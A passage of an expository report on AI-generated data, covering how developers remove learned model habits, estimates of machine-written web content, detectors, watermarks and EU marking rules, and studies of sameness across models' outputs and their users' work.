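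If the habit is common in the examples, the developer should filter them before the next model trains on them. The filter should remove only the unwarranted uses, or the model will also stop mentioning frogs where they belong. Training should then start from a version without the habit, which means repeating any useful training done since that version. If the habit persists even though it doesn't appear in the examples, the developer can have a model of a different origin write new ones.

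A case like the goblins requires both removing the reward and filtering the data. Reinforcement learning can bring the habit back if the reward remains, and examples left in the data can preserve it for many versions. A prompt instruction is useful while a corrected model is in training, but the developer should run the tests without it, since it would hide any goblins that remain.

The tests should also cover related habits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model sometimes picks up a trait similar to its teacher's more strongly than it picks up the teacher's own trait, so tests that count only goblins could miss a rise in trolls.

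## Keeping track of which training data people made

A habit is easier to trace through the training examples if somebody recorded which model wrote each one. A laboratory can record this for the examples it generates itself, but most pretraining text comes from the web, where authorship is often unknown.

Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, copies billions of public web pages about once a month, and developers filter these copies into training text. A crawl collects AI-written pages, such as shop descriptions, along with human-written ones, and collections of images and program code likewise pick up generated pictures and AI-written code. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found 18 websites that shared one advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait, so a crawler that relied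 on bylines would have counted them as human work.

### How much of the web is machine-made

In 2022 Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Later measurements are lower, but they vary a lot. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) gives the results of running the search-marketing company Ahrefs' own detector on 900,000 English pages, one per domain, that its crawler first found in April 2025. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used Pangram, a commercial detector, to test the longest paragraph of each newly published English page it took from the Internet Archive. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* averages the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 articles.

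*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, ran an open version of the Pangram detector on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same detector on 5.1 million pages in all languages, added a second detector for English, and corrected the results for both detectors' errors. A study by He and Govindan judged whole sites instead of pages.

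| Study | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | New pages, April 2025 | Wholly AI-generated | 2.5% |
| Law | New pages, April 2025 | A mixture of AI and human text | 71.7% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI-generated | 50% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI | 10% |
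| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | Significant signs of AI | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited | 24% |
| He and Govindan | Sites archived January–July 2026 | Mostly AI-generated sites | At least 20.9% |

Much of the variation comes from the age of the pages. A crawl includes many pages from before ChatGPT, which is why Pew's figure more than triples when they are left out. However, only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew's methodology, and those pages may not be typical. The AI share of new articles in Graphite's data could stay near 50% from early 2025 while Visokay and colleagues saw the share of all pages rise by 8.1 percentage points a year, because new pages with more AI text than the existing ones keep raising the average.

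The Ahrefs figures depend heavily on how AI pages are defined. Ahrefs' mixed category runs from pages with a little detected AI text to pages that are 99% AI, and the company published no error rate for its detector. Some of the 71.7% could therefore be pages written by people, with a few sentences wrongly flagged as AI. Dolezal and colleagues found less than half as many pages with AI text at about the same time.

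The gap between the estimates from Pew and from Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain, because both teams used Common Crawl and the same open detector. Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimate for English-only pages in August 2026 was 33%. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches 72% of AI pages, Pew's 10% becomes (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.72 − 0.01), or about 13%, which closes only a small part of the gap. Visokay and colleagues also extracted the main text and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters, while Pew used the whole text of each page and a different threshold. These differences probably matter, but neither team tested how much.

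An average for the web is a poor guide to any particular training set. Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5% for .com pages but only about 6% for .edu and .gov, and 17% for pages with no English. These figures are all for text on web pages and can't be used as rates for images or code. Dolezal and colleagues call for similar studies of images and other media.

### What detectors catch

Pangram is a classifier trained on labelled human and AI text. Binoculars, which He and Govindan used, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. General-purpose models can now also distinguish human from AI text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each identified 97% of the wholly AI-generated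 texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents this accurately at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. An average crawl contains about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to check, so a full check would cost roughly $43 million or $600 million at those prices. A developer can save money by checking only the pages that pass other filters, or by using a cheaper open detector that makes more mistakes.

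Detectors also go out of date. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the test. Updates can help. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that Pangram missed 66% of GPT-5.4's abstracts shortly after that model's release but did much better after an update.

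A crawl contains text from old models as well as new ones, so a detector has to cover them all. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors side by side, each set to flag 1% of human abstracts. Together they caught nearly every rewrite but flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, because each detector flagged some that the others didn't.

Judging a whole site produces fewer errors than judging single pages. With 15 pages per site, He and Govindan's method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human sites and missed about 2% of generated ones. After the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool in September 2026, the method missed all 67 new sites the researchers made with it, but Pangram caught them.

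Detectors wrongly flag some kinds of human writing more than others. He and Govindan's method flagged a site that hosts the Bible, because language models have memorised the text and predict it very accurately. Nakajima and Mizuno cite work in which detectors flagged writing by non-native English speakers more often. Filtering can therefore make the human writing in a training set less varied while it removes generated text. Detectors can also miss generated material that a person has rewritten. If someone retells a model's story in new words, a detector based on wording will let it through, although the plot came from the model.

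### Filtering a corpus that is 30% generated

Suppose a corpus has one million pages, of which 300,000 are generated. Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram detector wrongly flags 4.5% of pages written only in English and catches about 72% of AI text in English. It would remove 216,000 generated pages and leave 84,000. It would also discard 4.5% of the 700,000 human pages, or 31,500, and keep 668,500. The generated share of the filtered corpus is then:

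84,000 / (84,000 + 668,500) = 11.2%

The table repeats the calculation with other measured error rates. The bilingual row assumes that the detector still catches 72% of AI text.

| Detector and text | Human pages wrongly flagged | AI pages missed | Human pages discarded | Generated pages left | Generated share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram, English only | 4.5% | 28% | 31,500 | 84,000 | 11.2% |
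| Open Pangram, bilingual pages | 28.5% | 28% | 199,500 | 84,000 | 14.4% |
| Commercial Pangram, Graphite's articles | 1.84% | 1.4% | 12,900 | 4,200 | 0.6% |
| Pangram 3.3.2, Muse-Glimmer rewrites | 0.02% | 79.8% | 140 | 239,400 | 25.5% |

In the last row, the detector rarely flags human writing as generated, but the corpus stays almost as mixed as before. A low false-positive rate matters most to an accused writer, but a developer also needs to know how many generated pages the detector misses. Storing each page's score and the detector's version is better than permanently deleting flagged pages, because a later detector may classify some pages differently.

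### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark puts the evidence into the text as the model writes it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes SynthID-Text. Google has used it in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic based Claude's watermark on it. SynthID-Text draws several candidates for the next token and uses a secret key to give each a number that looks random. It then runs the candidates through a tournament in which the higher number wins.

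In a simplified version, the software draws two candidates and the key gives each token a 0 or a 1 with equal chance. If the candidates differ, the winner has a 1 three times out of four. In 100 tokens, a detector with the key should count about 75 ones, compared with about 50 in unmarked text, where chance typically shifts the count by 5. If the text is computer code and both draws give the same token 90% of the time, the expected count falls to 52.5, too close to 50 to show that the text is marked. Nemecek and colleagues found the same weakness in SynthID-Text, whose detection on code was near chance in their tests on two open models.

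The watermark mostly survives light editing, but a full rewrite removes it, and translation can weaken it badly. Android Authority reports that if Claude proofreads a person's text, only the corrections carry the watermark. Watermarking with one fixed key also makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike, so developers vary the random seed to limit this.

Watermarking to protect training data is older than chatbots. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) mentions a 2011 method, presumably used in Google Translate, for keeping automatic translations out of future training sets. A company can detect its own watermark because it holds the key, but it needs other companies' help to detect theirs. Anthropic currently offers detection only to eligible organisations, in a private preview. Older text has no watermark, and anyone who runs an open model can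 generate text without one.

Content Credentials, which follow a standard called C2PA, instead attach a cryptographically signed record to a file of how it was made. They suit images better than web text, since copying words out of a document leaves the record behind. Screenshots, format conversion and re-saving can also strip it, according to Ampere.sh's *Claude AI Watermark Explained*, so a missing record doesn't show how a file was made. Dolezal and colleagues suggest using such signatures to verify human work, which would avoid the need to detect the output of every new model. But a signature can only confirm what the signer recorded, so a person could type out a chatbot's answer and sign it as their own.

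### Old archives and commissioned work

Archives from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 are the easiest large source of human text to obtain. Visokay and colleagues ran the detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages collected between 2019 and 2021, and it flagged two as AI-generated. These archives still contain some machine-made text, such as automatic translations and output from early language models. Desai and colleagues excluded some supposedly pre-2022 web text from their human examples because it contained machine-translated spam or had AI-written summaries appended.

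The date an archive captured a page is more reliable than the date printed on it, which the site's owner can change. An old web address doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the page either. In a study by He and Govindan of 883 mostly machine-written sites with pages from before and after ChatGPT's launch, the detector Binoculars flagged 5.4% of the earlier pages and 65.3% of the later ones as machine-written. A developer who relied on the age of the address would have included the later pages too. The bigger limitation is that old archives contain nothing about later events and can't supply the new human data that helps keep successive models accurate.

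Licensed or commissioned work can fill that gap if its makers did the work themselves. A contracted supplier may use a chatbot, however, and He and Govindan cite evidence of machine-generated text in paid online piecework. Checking afterwards can end in a dispute. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its 2026 winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated, though the author denied using AI.

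Recording the writing process gives better evidence. AITDNA, one of the test collections Visokay and colleagues used, contains 353 texts by recruited authors, some of whom wrote with AI help. For the AI-assisted texts, it records the share of tokens that the models produced; the median is 77%. A developer who commissions work could keep similar records, though the records would miss anything a writer copied from a chatbot on another device.

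### Marking rules in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative systems to mark the text, images, audio and video they generate in a machine-readable, detectable form. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. AI-generated text on matters of public interest also needs a clear label, unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content*. Dolezal and colleagues note that other countries have also passed detection or watermarking rules.

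By August, about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking, which commits them to providing ways to detect their marks. Anthropic applies its marks worldwide to Claude models launched since 2 August, and has said it is working on earlier ones. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside Google or Anthropic can yet verify how well the deployed text watermarks work.

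These duties cover what a model produces. Developers decide what to do with marked text that turns up in a crawl, and companies disclose less about how they handle it. An outsider can't work out how much of Claude Opus 5's training data people made from Anthropic's public summary, described earlier.

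## Sameness across different models and among their users

Companies can't easily keep one another's outputs out of their training data, and they train on much of the same human writing. Homogenisation could therefore spread across their models and to the people who use them.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They compared the answers' embeddings on a scale where identical answers score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers were more alike within a model than between models, but Jiang and colleagues worry more about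 the similarity between models, because combining several models may add little variety. When asked for a motto about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same one word for word.

The researchers also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the ratings with scores from reward models and AI judges. The scores matched people's ratings less well among answers of similar quality and among answers that people disagreed about. The study didn't test whether the most common answers scored higher, though later papers sometimes describe its finding that way.

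The main objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will be more similar than that. They found that pairs of answers giving different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some of the effect therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

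Schaeffer and colleagues also re-counted the answers in the study's best-known example, in which metaphors for time seemed to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. In the original data they examined, 90% of the answers used a river and 3% used weaving. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the result could reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received.

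*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 23 open models with human answers to the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. The human answers came from an older collection that volunteers had written for a chatbot project. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from different people, 0.750 between different models and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model. Switching models therefore gives a user more variety than asking one model again, but less than asking different people. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque.

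The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the comparison. Shortening all the answers to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between one model and different people, but the researchers didn't report this check for different models.

### The one-word census

One-word answers avoid the problems of both length and embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models to name a tree, a tool, a painter and so on, in one word. The first version, in July 2026, covered 44 models. By October it had grown to 105 models and 96 prompts, with up to eight answers per model to each prompt. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer took at least 80% of the total. When asked simply to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

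Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given everyone else's:

surprisal = −log₂((times other models gave the answer + 1) / (their total answers + number of distinct answers))

If the other models gave 800 answers of 10 different kinds, including 760 oaks and 8 maples, oak would score 0.09 bits and maple 6.5. Each extra bit means the other models are half as likely to give that answer. The models' average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's small Phi-4. Models tuned to play personas and those with little post-training tended to score high, while the large companies' main assistants tended to score low. Written reasoning made answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 models where Parikh could turn it off.

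Even when models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the same alternative. When they didn't name ketchup as a condiment, they named mustard 91% of the time.

People also favour certain answers, but less strongly than models do. Parikh compared models' answers in 20 categories with a study that had recorded the first examples people thought of. On average, the top answer in a category made up 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people but made up only 3 of 828 answers from models. The human participants were American students around 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more. The procedures also differed, since the students listed as many examples as they could.

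### Similar ideas in different words

A single similarity score can hide differences in how models write. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures, from vocabulary to the use of lists. For each measure, they calculated:

normalised similarity = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within models)

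The random distance comes from pairs of answers drawn from all prompts and models. A result of 1 means that different models' answers to a prompt are as close to each other as one model's own answers are. For embeddings, the distance was 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between different models and 0.101 within one model, which gives 0.719/0.794, or about 0.91. The last column of the table uses 15 of the models, from five families with a release in each year.

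| Measure | Normalised similarity | Change in distance between models, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.91 | −10% |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.81 | +10% |
| Use of lists | 0.70 | −40% |
| Length | 0.43 | +32% |
| Shared word sequences | 0.34 | +1% |
| Opening phrases | 0.12 | +85% |

Different models therefore tend to express similar ideas in different words. A good deal of similarity in content remains here after separating it from form, though the objection that some measures confuse the two is partly right. The embeddings were also an imperfect measure of content. Their scores correlated at 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.61 for sentence-by-sentence matching.

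It is less clear whether models are still becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings and found that variety across models fell over three years of releases. The first row of the table shows the same trend, but the second shows the opposite. In the one-word census, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while some recent Claude models became less so. Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from large ones. There is better evidence that each model's own outputs are becoming more alike. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, distances within models fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly.

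### Why separate models agree

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists several possible causes of sameness across models, including shared web data, similar architectures and similar training methods. Models may also learn from one another's outputs, or from people and reward models with the same preferences. These causes overlap, but tests at different stages of training can partly separate them.

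Some of the agreement exists before post-training. Parikh took the six or so most common answers in each category and checked which one several base models assigned the highest probability. In 56–68% of categories, it was the answer that most of the 105 models give, compared with 17% by chance. Word frequency alone can't explain this preference. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in ordinary text, but models named "potato" as a vegetable only 4 times in 828.

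These results point to shared pretraining data, but they don't show whether the base models learned a preference from people or from earlier models, because recent web text includes chatbot answers. Base models trained only on text from before 2022 would be a better test.

Fine-tuning on examples then makes the shared preferences much stronger. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the share of answers matching the most common one rose from 23% to 54% at this stage, and later stages added only a few points. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also found that a model's answers were already very similar after fine-tuning. They argue that this stage reveals and amplifies existing preferences but doesn't introduce them.

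To test this, they fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, which included metaphors but none about the test topics. The model still developed a favourite comparison for four of the five topics. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still preferred rivers, which appeared in 48% of its metaphors. But five to seven copies of the sandwich example were enough to teach it the new comparison, so fine-tuning can introduce a preference if the data repeats it.

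Two findings about OLMo models support this qualification. The 32-billion-parameter base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 tries, but the fine-tuned version picked it 14% of the time. OLMo 3 also often writes about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, a name that is rare in web text and literature. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces this pattern to about 3,000 of the 79,000 stories in the model's post-training data.

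Preference training may make different models' longer answers more alike. Qiu and colleagues followed OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 through the same training stages and found that the embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO. The Allen Institute for AI developed both, so shared data or methods could explain part of this. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) also cites work finding that a single model's outputs lose variety mainly during DPO and little during fine-tuning.

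The evidence about models learning from one another is mixed. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) estimates that most of the models it tested had learned heavily from other models' outputs, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as exceptions. Yet later Claude and Gemini models are among the most conventional in the one-word census, so copying can't be the only cause of conventional answers unless their training changed in the meantime. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) also finds that different companies' models tend to use different character names: Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen for Claude, Elara Voss for GPT, and Aris Thorne for Gemini. Widespread copying of stories would probably have made these names more alike.

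Training models on scores that reflect the same preferences could make them more alike. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models trained on one widely used preference collection and found that their preferences differed systematically from people's. Developers who rely on that collection may therefore reward the same faults. The evidence is weaker for AI judges. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small models through training. The models' stories became more predictable, but when the models judged other stories, the estimated increase in their preference for predictable ones was below one percentage point in every case. The data can't rule out an increase of about five points.

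The developer's choices still matter when models share a base. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 come from the same pretrained model, but they scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits in the census. Fine-tuning also doesn't always produce sameness. Skobelev and colleagues used enough human answers in fine-tuning to bring models close to human variety.

### Stories, essays and brainstorming

Users may carry this sameness into their own work. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers benefited most. But these stories were also more similar to one another.

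Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write argumentative essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made different people's essays significantly more alike. The model's contributions caused most of this effect, and the text people wrote themselves was no less varied. This suggests that people accepted similar text from the model rather than starting to think alike.

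Later studies have mostly found similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, combined 28 studies with about 8,200 participants. People with AI help produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less varied. In an experiment with 118 people in India and the United States, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) also found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

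*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2025) found the opposite effect on variety. In its experiment, more than 800 people saw example ideas before giving their own. Some examples came from ChatGPT and others from earlier participants, so ideas could build on one another. Seeing many AI examples made the group's ideas more varied but did not make individual ideas more creative. AI may have increased variety here because participants also saw human ideas, whereas each writer in the story experiment could turn only to GPT-4.

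In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) studied more than four million works from an online art platform. Among artists who adopted image generators, the average novelty of subject matter fell over time, but the novelty of the most original works rose. Because artists chose whether to adopt the tools, this is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be.

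### Published and spoken language

Words that chatbots use unusually often have spread through published writing. Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release, and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. Characters that the models often generate have spread as well. *The Ghost Couple* describes a pen name with 88 books on Amazon in which Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen are recurring protagonists.

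Speech is better evidence than published text of whether people have changed their own language, because a model may have written the text. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts, and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after its release. Some speakers may have read from scripts written with a chatbot, although this is less likely in casual podcasts. The rise of a few words also doesn't show that speech as a whole has become less varied.

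### Loops between images and captions

Models can also narrow each other's outputs without any training. In *Autonomous Language-Image Generation Loops Converge to Generic Visual Motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draw a picture from a prompt. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture, and that description became the next prompt. After 100 rounds, 700 runs with varied starting prompts had settled on 12 main motifs, including stormy lighthouses and grand interiors. Other pairs of models gave similar results.

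Neither model's weights changed, so this differs from model collapse and from training models on each other's selected outputs. A small bias in each exchange is enough to produce this sameness. Suppose that in each round a lighthouse has a 99% chance of remaining a lighthouse, and any other scene has a 2% chance of becoming one. The long-run share of lighthouses is then 0.02/(0.02 + 0.01), or 67%, whatever the first prompt was. A run that starts with another scene has a 63% chance of showing a lighthouse after 100 rounds. Nobody intervened in the experiment, and a person who rejected dull pictures or added new instructions could break the loop.

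### Shared standards and varied use

Models should agree when a question has one correct answer, and some of the variety they lose in training consists of mistakes. But this doesn't explain the similar answers in the census, where every familiar tree was a correct answer. Shared human standards explain more, since people also tend to think of the same examples first. However, the most common answer was about twice as dominant among models as among people.

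People can also use the same tool in different ways. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased variety measured by embeddings. The strongest ones also cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, although the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

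Asking for something unusual helps less if many users do it. When Parikh asked the 44 models in the earlier panel for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain request. But 44% of the answers were durian, so users who each ask for something unusual may still get the same answer.
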